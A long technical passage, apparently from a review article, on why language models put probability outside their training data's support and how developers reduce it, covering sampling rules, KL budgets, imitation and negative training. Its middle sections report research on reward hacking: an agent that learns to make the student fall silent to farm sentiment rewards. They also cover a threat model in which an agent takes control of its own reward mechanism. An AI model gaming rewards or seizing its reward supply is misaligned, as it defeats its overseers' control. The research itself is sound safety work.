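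This account explains why long inputs and open-ended requests are worst affected. They have more good answers, so each one has less probability. In the translation model that Yoshida and colleagues tested, the probability of an empty output fell as the input grew longer, but more slowly than the probability of each good answer. The account also fits a 2018 finding by Myle Ott and colleagues that adding training examples whose "translation" was a copy of the source made search fail more often.

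Both papers found that the most probable translations are usually good when the length is fixed at a suitable value. Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to the length of the human translation, on sentences where this was feasible, and it scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for beam search. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable translations of a given length, up to twelve tokens, were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length allowed a whole sentence. The search goes wrong when it compares texts of different lengths. Dividing the log probability by the length corrects the length but not every other fault, because a copy of the prompt can be as long as a good answer.

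Noise that is common but spread over many variants harms sampling more than search. Suppose a model has learned perfectly from 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. A sample contains ten mistakes on average and is free of them only about three times in 100,000, but the mode, the single most likely story, has none. Search is more vulnerable to errors that have little total probability but concentrate it on a few outputs.

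An ordinary sample almost never matches the mode, the most probable text. In an example from Aboulalaâ, the leading token has probability 0.45. If that held at every position, a sample of 100 tokens would match the greedy text with probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) lists several explanations for what researchers call the inadequacy of the mode. One is that the mode often lies outside the model's typical set.

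If the training data include some empty translations, the empty string is inside the data support, so the error doesn't come from off-support probability. But exact search would just as easily find a string outside the support that had the same small probability.

### How much a KL budget allows

Reinforcement learning searches for reward instead of probability, and the reverse-KL penalty, or a fixed KL budget, keeps the trained agent close to a base model. Let A be a set of outputs to which the base model gives probability b. By the omission formula, an agent that produces only outputs in A, in the base model's proportions, has

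KL(agent||base) = −log b

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can therefore always behave in a way that the base model would behave once in 22,026 times. With 20 nats, the figure is once in 485 million.

If A lies outside the data support, giving it a probability of one in 22,026 adds only 0.000045 nats to the base model's training loss, yet an agent whose divergence from the base model is limited to 10 nats can put all its probability on A. Best-of-N sampling makes any output at most N times as probable as before, so its divergence from the base model is at most log N, and drawing 22,026 answers stays within 10 nats.

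### Two small divergences and an infinite one

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A developer wants to keep the agent's policy close to a trusted one, such as the behaviour of careful people, but usually has only a base model that imitates the trusted policy. Maximum likelihood makes KL(trusted||base) small, and the KL budget makes KL(agent||base) small. Cohen and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that KL(agent||trusted) can still be infinite.

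Their proof uses a single action that a policy either takes or does not take. Choose any ε above zero. The trusted policy never takes the action, and the base model takes it with probability r, which is half of ε or half of 1, whichever is smaller. The agent copies the base model exactly. Then

- KL(agent||base) = 0
- KL(trusted||base) = −log(1 − r), which is at most ε
- KL(agent||trusted) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the trusted policy never does.

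KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions that are each close to a third can be far from each other. The order of its arguments also matters here, because the base model comes second in both small divergences. If the base model is the weather model that gives sandstorms a probability of 0.02, an agent rewarded for forecasting them could do so every day with a divergence of −log 0.02, or 3.9 nats, from the base model. If the developer could measure the agent's divergence from the true weather instead, any finite limit on it would rule out even one such forecast.

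Limiting the total variation distance would be worse. A limit of 0.01 lets an agent move 0.01 of its probability to any action, including one the trusted policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more probable, which is dangerous if the reward is wrong. The result holds even when the base model copies the trusted policy perfectly.

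### A simple plan after an unprecedented event

Proposition 1 shows that the failure is possible, and Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that it must be possible for one idealised imitator. This imitator is a Bayesian predictor that considers every computer program that could predict the next action. A program of n bits has a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator multiplies each weight by the probability the program gave to the actions observed so far, then predicts with the weighted average. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly.

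Let E be an event that has never happened, and let U be the utility that the agent maximises. The argument has four steps.

1. Take any program s. Write a variant, s′, that makes the same predictions as s until E happens and afterwards predicts the actions of a planner that achieves almost the highest possible utility.
2. The variant is longer than s by at most Δ bits. These bits describe U, E, a number that tells the planner when its plan is good enough, and a small fixed amount of code. The starting weight of s′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s.
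3. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. The weights of all the programs add up to 1, so the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ). Once E has happened, the imitator gives any sequence of the planner's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the planner gives it.

KL(planner||imitator) is therefore at most Δ log 2 nats. The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but valid bound. If Δ were 100 bits, the total divergence over the rest of the planner's lifetime would be at most 69 nats. Over a million actions, that is an average of at most 0.00007 nats per action.

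This theorem depends on unseen inputs, whereas Proposition 1 concerns misplaced output probability. No history in the training data contains E, so only the imitator's preference for short programs determines its predictions for histories that do. The people it imitates might never act as the planner does, but the training data doesn't rule out that they would.

The bound contains no term for the amount of training data. With more data, more of the simplest events have already happened, so E must be more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. One such event is reaching a particular step T, which takes few bits to describe if T is a round number. Their proof sets no limit on how long the agent must wait, though the next round number is usually close. While it waits,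 the agent can copy the base model without adding any divergence from it.

Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that could earn the maximum reward by taking control of the mechanism that supplies it. A utility that adds up rewards is a very short program, so a plan to maximise it would use little of the budget. But the theorem shows only that a near-optimal policy exists within the budget, not that a training method would find one.

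### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent with Mixtral as its base model wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply's sentiment was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

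An ordinary penalty per token did not work well. A weak penalty did not restrain the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a stronger one stopped it from learning. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network that keeps the total divergence over a conversation within a set budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

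The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence takes so few tokens that many rewards fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget on the first few silent turns. Staying silent after that used little more, because Mixtral assigns high probability to continuing an established pattern. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for all of this, but it used most of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

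GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and chose which had the better teacher and which had the more complex and unpredictable teacher. The table gives the share of comparisons each side won, with a margin of error of about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
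| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total divergence budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent behaves like its base model. The researchers advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

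They also doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If they are right, the 10-nat agent is probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data, although it is within 10 nats of the model. Their estimate is a guess, since they had no way to count such conversations. Mixtral was also trained on many kinds of text, some of which may repeat one line over and over, so part of the probability it assigns to silence could be correct.

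The experiment shows an agent using a small budget to switch to simple behaviour that has low probability under the base model. It doesn't confirm the theorem, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim that it does. Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and they consider both it and the reinforcement learning too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They also did not verify that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal, and silence is simple for other reasons.

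### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to replace the Bayesian average with a pessimistic imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of plausible programs and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two weather models are both plausible:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
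| Sun | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sandstorm | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.9. With the remaining probability of 0.1, the imitator makes no forecast and asks a person for help.

If the trusted policy is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Every ratio of agent to imitator is then at least as large as the ratio of agent to trusted policy, so

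KL(agent||imitator) ≥ KL(agent||trusted)

and a budget for the left side also limits the right side. If people would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no finite budget permits it. The planner's variants of each program may still be in the set, but they can't raise a minimum.

This guarantee requires a plausibility threshold below δ times the trusted policy's starting weight, so that the policy is included with probability at least 1 − δ. If the policy's program is 1,000 bits long, this weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the imitator has to consider very implausible programs until the data eliminate them. The more these programs disagree, the more often it requests help.

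Requests become rarer over time, because the sum over all steps of the cubed probability of asking is finite. But the sum would still be finite if the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), which would mean about 6,600 requests in the first million steps and more requests indefinitely after that. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Several separately trained networks might approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

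In a LessWrong forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one participant objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people could not. Another argued that rewards extend to new situations further than behaviour does, since a person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken any of the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, since they list the limit on superhuman performance among their method's drawbacks. They aim for an agent that is somewhat better than people and not catastrophic.

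Another proposal makes the agent itself cautious. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a Bayesian agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which thinks a large negative reward, −L, is possible. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes averse to novel schemes. Suppose its usual behaviour earns 0.9 and a new scheme would earn either 1 or −L. If L = 1,000, the scheme is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance of getting −L is below about one in 10,000.

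### When errors in the reward are extreme

The failure that Cohen and colleagues describe would disappear if the base model were identical to the trusted policy, but in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found another that would remain. They write the reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the base model's outputs have extremely large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

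If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen level. To construct it, take all the outputs with reward above t and raise their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) log [(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

For c = 10, the cost depends on the tail:

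| Threshold t | Cost if P(reward > t) = 1/t³ | Cost if P(reward > t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail in the middle column, the penalty approaches zero as t grows, because the policy has to produce these outputs so rarely. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy's true utility is no better than the base model's. With light tails and errors independent of utility, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit, if utility has no upper limit.

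Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. The highest-reward token sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They did not search every possible sequence, so more extreme rewards may exist.

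Light tails are not enough if errors and utility are related, and Kwa and colleagues think they usually are. They suggest this is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising small reward models too far reduced true quality. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it does not prevent the failures Cohen and colleagues describe. Their theorem already assumes a utility between 0 and 1, and their agents' reward for each reply was also bounded.

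### Why later training needs broad probability

A base model that gave probability only to its most typical outputs would give a search less to exploit, but it would also exclude rare good answers. Suppose a model gives the correct proof of a theorem a probability of 0.001. One sample will almost certainly fail, but best-of-5,000 sampling with a reliable checker succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time. If the probability were 10⁻⁹, the same method would succeed about once in 200,000 runs of 5,000 samples.

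Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile. Draw a prompt x and a response y from the data. The profile is the probability that the model underestimates the response by a factor of at least N:

Cov_N = P[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N ]

Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile, meaning one with low values, is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. For reinforcement learning methods, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. This is plausible, because an agent that learns from its own samples gets no reward for an answer it never produces.

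The forward KL averages log(p/q), while the profile records how often this logarithm is large, so the two can differ greatly. The weather model fitted to ten days without snow has an infinite forward KL, but its Cov_N is only 0.1 for every N above 1, since snow accounts for a tenth of days. The forward KL does bound the profile:

Cov_N ≤ KL(p||q) / (log N − 1), for N above e

At N = 1,000, a forward KL of 1 nat limits the profile to 17 per cent, but one of 10 nats sets no limit. The forward KL of a whole text generally grows with its length, so this bound soon becomes useless as texts get longer.

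Chen and colleagues' main result is that, if the model class contains p, maximum likelihood can learn good coverage faster than it reduces the forward KL, and without the same dependence on length. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the forward KL at the end of training grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile did not. During training, coverage sometimes got worse while the forward KL kept improving, and for large N the coverage profile predicted the success of best-of-N sampling better than the forward KL did.

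The data must also contain correct responses for the later task, because good coverage of p does not help if p never gives a correct response. If p gives one a tenth of the time, a profile of 0.01 at N/10 means that best-of-N sampling fails on up to about a tenth of prompts.

Off-support mass barely affects coverage. If a model places ε of its probability outside the support and is otherwise accurate, it underestimates the probability of every real response by the same factor, 1/(1 − ε). For the image model that puts 99 per cent of its probability on noise, this factor is at most 100, so Cov_N is zero for every N above 100. Drawing 500 samples would produce at least one good image 99 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore use even this model, but only with a reward that never scores noise above a good image. Each extra draw adds another chance of sampling noise that the reward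 wrongly scores higher.

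## How can probability outside the data support be reduced?

To reduce probability outside the data support, a developer has to separate invalid outputs from valid ones that are missing from the training sample. Positive examples don't show which is which, so the developer has to add information, such as an assumption about which outputs are bad, negative examples, or new data. Switching to a different divergence does not provide this information by itself.

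### Truncation at sampling time

The cheapest remedy leaves the trained model alone. At each step, truncation sampling sets the probability of some tokens to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and samples from them. It assumes that the improbable tokens are the bad ones. Three common rules cut the list in different places:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops once the total reaches a set share, such as 0.9.
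- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

Suppose a model completes "Tomorrow will be" with the probabilities below, and people never write "purple" or "spoon" there.

| Next word | Model | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p at 0.9 | Min-p at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.46 | 0.554 | 0.505 | 0.469 |
| rainy | 0.25 | 0.301 | 0.275 | 0.255 |
| cloudy | 0.12 | 0.145 | 0.132 | 0.122 |
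| windy | 0.08 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| snowy | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.041 |
| foggy | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| purple | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| spoon | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules remove the two impossible words. If the model is otherwise accurate, top-k also removes 15 per cent of what people write, and top-p removes 7 per cent. Min-p removes none of it here because its cut-off, 0.05 × 0.46 = 0.023, falls between the probabilities of "foggy" and "purple". With a fraction of 0.1 instead of 0.05, it would also have removed "snowy" and "foggy".

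Truncation therefore reduces the probability outside the data support but gives some real text zero probability. Top-p raises the forward KL from 0.020 nats to infinity and lowers the reverse KL from infinity to 0.074 nats. The lost coverage grows with text length. If a rule cuts 1 per cent of real continuations at every step, only 0.004 per cent of real 1,000-token texts remain possible.

### The model as a smoothed distribution

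Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why improbable tokens might be the bad ones. A model hedges to avoid infinite loss on unexpected words, and they write its prediction at each prefix as a mixture:

q = λp + (1 − λ)u

Here u is a smoothing distribution that is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. A word outside the support gets its probability only from u. If λ is at least 0.8, the vocabulary has 50,000 words and u is exactly uniform, then such a word has a probability of at most 0.000004, so any word with a higher probability must be a real continuation.

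They also assume that the model hedges less when many words can follow, which they call probably their most tenuous assumption. It gives a limit that falls as the entropy H of the prediction rises. Their own rule, η-sampling, combines the two limits and keeps words with a probability above

min(τ, √τ exp(−H))

At τ = 0.0009, the cut-off is 0.0009 for entropies up to 3.5 nats and falls to 0.000027 at 7 nats. By this standard, top-p cuts too many words where the model is confident. For example, GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other word.

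Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the danger of smoothing with a model that predicts each word from the previous four. Without smoothing, the model generated locally coherent text. When they mixed in a uniform distribution, the text turned into nonsense after the first word from outside the model's original support. The new four-word history had never occurred in training, so the model had only the uniform distribution to predict from.

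However, real errors are often not uniform noise. Suppose a model has not learned someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Min-p keeps every date, and so does η-sampling, whose cut-off here is about 0.00008. Top-p at 0.9 keeps 329 dates, at least 328 of them wrong. Because the probabilities are equal, no rule based on them alone can identify the correct date.

Truncation improved the text generated by early models. Hewitt and colleagues used Mauve, which measures similarity to human text, to compare sampling methods on four sizes of GPT-2. Plain sampling scored between 0.37 and 0.88, while top-p and η-sampling both scored between 0.87 and 0.94. When people judged which of two endings more plausibly belonged to a long document, they chose η-sampling over top-p by 159 to 118, with 17 ties.

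Cutting too many possible next words also made repetition harder to escape. When a prompt already repeated a phrase, the second-largest GPT-2 kept repeating it in 47 per cent of completions under top-p and 26 per cent under η-sampling. If the model assigns nearly all its probability to continuing the loop, top-p removes every word that would end it.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025) proposed min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* as a way to balance quality and diversity better, especially at high temperatures. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that Nguyen et al. had left out a third of their human ratings. Min-p was significantly better in five of 12 comparisons with plain sampling and top-p, but in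 only one after correcting for the number of tests.

They also tested nine model families and sizes on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, at 31 temperatures. When every sampler had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. According to Schaeffer (2026), Nguyen and colleagues added the missing data and withdrew their figures on adoption but kept their central claims.

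The sweep compares each sampler's best score, so it reveals little about how well a sampler works at a temperature where the others fail. The samplers could differ there. Suppose, for example, that one good token has a probability of 0.98 and 50,000 impossible tokens share the other 0.02. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales, which raises the impossible tokens' share to 97 per cent. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps about 44,800 of them, while min-p at 0.05 keeps only the good token.

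Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. Three of them had worked on the min-p paper. Their comparison includes top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest. Temperature scales the distances between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so it never changes which tokens top-nσ keeps. The last two columns give the share of 50 software problems that an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B solved.

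| Rule | Median tokens kept, temperature 1 | Median tokens kept, temperature 2 | Solved, temperature 1 | Solved, temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | all | all | 46% | 0% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 | 46% | 0% |
| Min-p at 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 46% | 48% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 52% | 52% |

None of the differences at temperature 1 is statistically significant. The results also depend on whether temperature is applied before truncation, as it was in these tests and is by default in several popular programs. If truncation comes first, each rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature, and Roush and colleagues report that min-p then stops collapsing.

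La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, reached a similar conclusion with thirteen models of up to 12 billion parameters. Six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because they ran on to the length limit or never gave an answer. Truncation recovered most of that loss in the models with a full sampler comparison. In models that kept their accuracy, the largest gain from any truncation rule at temperature 0.7 or 1.0 was 3.3 points, though with only 50 questions per task, a gain of up to 9 points can't be ruled out.

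Samplers with similar accuracy can produce different text. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that most rules keep the top of the same sorted list, so one rule's set always contains the other's. In the weather example, top-k keeps 0.83 of the probability and top-p keeps 0.91, so the two can share random draws and produce the same token with probability 0.83/0.91, or 91 per cent. When Khanbayov and Kurban linked min-p and top-p this way on mathematics problems, 73 per cent of the paired texts diverged within 256 tokens, but across eight pairs of samplers, accuracy differed by at most 2.4 points.

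Together, these results support min-p's critics at ordinary temperatures and its advocates at high temperatures, although top-nσ does even better than min-p at high temperatures. A developer who doesn't need a high temperature can avoid the problem by lowering the temperature.

### An oracle for invalid outputs

A program that recognises invalid outputs supplies what the training sample lacks. A LaTeX compiler, for example, can check whether a formula compiles. Hanneke and colleagues study a learner that draws examples from p and can also ask an "invalidity oracle" about any output. Let Q be the family of models and Inv(q) the probability that q generates an invalid output. The learner's task is to

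minimise Σ p(x) L(q(x)) over all q in Q with Inv(q) = 0

where L is a loss with an upper limit M, such as the capped log loss. The learner may exceed the best possible loss by a tolerance a and generate invalid outputs with probability up to b.

If the learner must return a member of Q, the task can be infeasible. Suppose every model in Q outputs 0 half the time and some other number the rest of the time. The data are always 0, and the only valid outputs are 0 and one hidden number. The learner has to find the hidden number by asking whether one candidate after another is valid. A learner that may return any distribution can avoid this search by returning one that always outputs 0.

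Their Theorem 2 gives an exponential lower bound for a more natural family. The outcomes are strings of d binary digits. Each model fills a particular set of positions with random digits and puts 0 everywhere else. Every string in the data contains a single 1. A string is valid if it has fewer than d/6 ones, or if all its ones lie within a hidden set of d/3 positions. The loss counts the data strings that the model can't generate, so the best valid model puts random digits in exactly the hidden positions.

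The data don't reveal those positions, because every position is equally common in the data. Questions about strings with very few ones always get the answer "valid", and questions about strings with more than d/3 ones always get "invalid". Each question about a string between these extremes eliminates at most one of e^(d/216) candidate sets, or about 10²⁰ sets for d = 10,000. The bound holds even if the learner is allowed to generate invalid strings a quarter of the time.

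A learner that can leave Q needs far fewer questions. Hanneke and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Fit the model in Q with the lowest loss on the examples, among those that cannot generate any output already known to be invalid.
2. Draw outputs from this model and ask the oracle about them.
3. If all are valid, return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the list and go back to step 1.

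If about M/a rounds produce no acceptable model, the learner picks one of the fitted models at random. It releases an output of that model only if a model from a later round could also generate it, and otherwise releases a known valid output. Later models had to avoid every invalid output found in earlier rounds, so they share very few invalid outputs with the chosen model. This check blocks a valid output only if the chosen round was the last one whose model could generate it, which is unlikely for a random round.

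The number of questions is proportional to M² log|Q| / (a²b), where |Q| is the number of models. With a million models, M = 10, a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, this is about 14 million, ignoring the constant factor. However, step 1 needs models that can give an output exactly zero probability and an optimiser that can enforce this. A softmax network can't give any output exactly zero probability.

If the checker still works when people use the model, a simpler method is to discard each invalid output and draw again. A model with an off-support mass of 0.2 needs 1.25 draws on average. The valid outputs keep their relative probabilities, so the model loses no coverage. But most questions that people ask a language model have no such checker.

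### Training against negative examples

Without an oracle, a developer can guess which outputs are bad. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), targets repetition. At each position, it lists the tokens that have already appeared in the text, leaves out the correct next token, and penalises the rest. The dialogue paper *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) gives the loss as

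log loss − α Σ log(1 − q(c | prefix))

where the sum runs over the listed tokens c. Each term has the same form as the cost of off-support mass, −log(1 − ε). Its derivative with respect to the token's own logit is q(c), which is exactly what the log loss already gives a token that doesn't occur. With one listed token and α = 1, the method therefore only doubles an existing push, and this push still fades as q(c) falls.

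*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes a version for whole sequences, in which the model writes a continuation and the penalty applies to every token in a repeated phrase. Training alternates between these penalty updates and ordinary likelihood updates. The penalty therefore applies after prefixes that the model wrote itself, where maximum likelihood may give no gradient.

The dialogue paper reports that unlikelihood training reduces repetition and the overuse of common words. The method also distorts correct predictions, because people do repeat words. If a word already in the text has probability 0.2 of being the right next token, and it is the only token on the penalty list, the combined loss at α = 1 is lowest when the model gives it probability 0.11. A false date that appears only once is never put on the list, so the method does not penalize it.

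Outlier exposure uses negative examples of inputs instead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a detector on a second dataset of unfamiliar examples. For a classifier with K classes, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a loss that favours equal probabilities on the outliers:

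average log loss on the data + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ log q(k | x)]

where λ now sets the weight of the outliers. With ten classes, an outlier to which the model gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest evenly costs 6.12 nats, compared with 2.30 nats for an even split. Inputs that had no weight in the loss now have some.

Hendrycks and colleagues report significantly better anomaly detection in image and language tasks, including for kinds of anomaly missing from the second dataset. They also used the method to reduce the likelihood paradox, in which models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers. But the method has limits, because the classifier that Hein and colleagues trained to have low confidence on noise still had high confidence on some inputs close to noise.

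### Feedback on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning and preference training use feedback on outputs that aren't evaluated in maximum likelihood training. For example, an invented reference isn't in the training data, but the model will produce it if asked often enough, and a judge can then mark it as wrong.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to a common valid answer, 0.2 to a valid answer missing from the training sample, and 0.2 to an invalid one. The reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, so the average reward is 0.8. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to an answer's logit is the model's probability for that answer, q(y), times the difference between the answer's reward and the average reward.

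| Answer | Push from maximum likelihood on the sample | Push from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common valid answer | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Valid answer missing from the sample | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Invalid answer | −0.20 | −0.16 |

Unlike maximum likelihood, the reward distinguishes between the last two answers. But it doesn't lower the invalid answer's probability any more strongly than maximum likelihood does, and its effect also shrinks as q(y) gets smaller. The judge will hardly ever score an error that occurs once in a million samples.

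The table also shows how training can lose diversity. Both valid answers earn the same reward, but the common one's logit rises three times as fast. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, with no KL penalty and freely adjustable logits, the rarer valid answer falls from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent when the invalid answer reaches 1 per cent, and to about 3 per cent when the invalid answer reaches 0.1 per cent. A reverse-KL penalty pulls the valid answers back towards their original proportions.

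Preference training uses pairs of answers, often written by a language model, of which a judge preferred one. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, minimises

−log σ( β [ log(q(w)/p_ref(w)) − log(q(l)/p_ref(l)) ] )

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, p_ref is the model before this stage and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss depends only on the two answers in the pair. Suppose the reference gives each of them 0.4 and everything else 0.2. If training changes these figures to 0.3 for w, 0.003 for l and 0.697 for everything else, the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.49. The rejected answer has almost gone, but the preferred one is also less likely, and most of the probability has moved to texts that nobody judged. Some of them may be invalid.

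Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3's score on a mathematics contest. But in nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model ended up giving only one of two equally rewarded answers. These experiments measured accuracy and variety rather than probability outside the data support.

La Rosa's tests give more recent, indirect evidence about improbable tokens. Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B come from the same base model and differ only in post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro and Hermes-3-8B lost 19. Post-training must therefore affect how much harm a flatter distribution does, but La Rosa could not identify which part of post-training causes the difference.

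### Broader data and abstention

The remaining remedies change the data distribution, and with it the support. New examples can bring some previously unseen inputs into the support. If 1 per cent of the photographs in the collection of camels and cows showed camels in meadows, a classifier that uses only the background would have a loss 0.046 nats higher than one that uses only the animal, so training would favour the one that uses the animal.

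A developer can also add training texts that contain a mistake followed by its correction. These texts train the model on prefixes that it would otherwise encounter only after making a mistake during generation. Ordinary maximum likelihood would also train the model to make the mistakes, but the developer can avoid this by leaving the mistaken tokens out of the loss and using them only as input.

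More data still can't cover every text or fact, and wider collection also brings in more human errors, which then belong to the support.

Abstention gives the model a valid output for questions it can't answer. Hanneke and colleagues suggest a dummy symbol that always counts as valid, and "I don't know" can serve this purpose for a language model. If the training data include "I don't know" as an answer to birthday questions, the model can learn to give that answer instead of guessing a date. The developer still has to work out which questions should have that answer, because the model may have learned some facts and not others.

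A reward can train the model itself to choose between answering and abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −c and abstaining earns 0, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With c = 4 the threshold is 80 per cent, and with c = 0 the model should always guess. This works only if the model accurately estimates its chance of being right. Some networks are nearly certain of wrong answers far from their training data, so they will answer when they should abstain.
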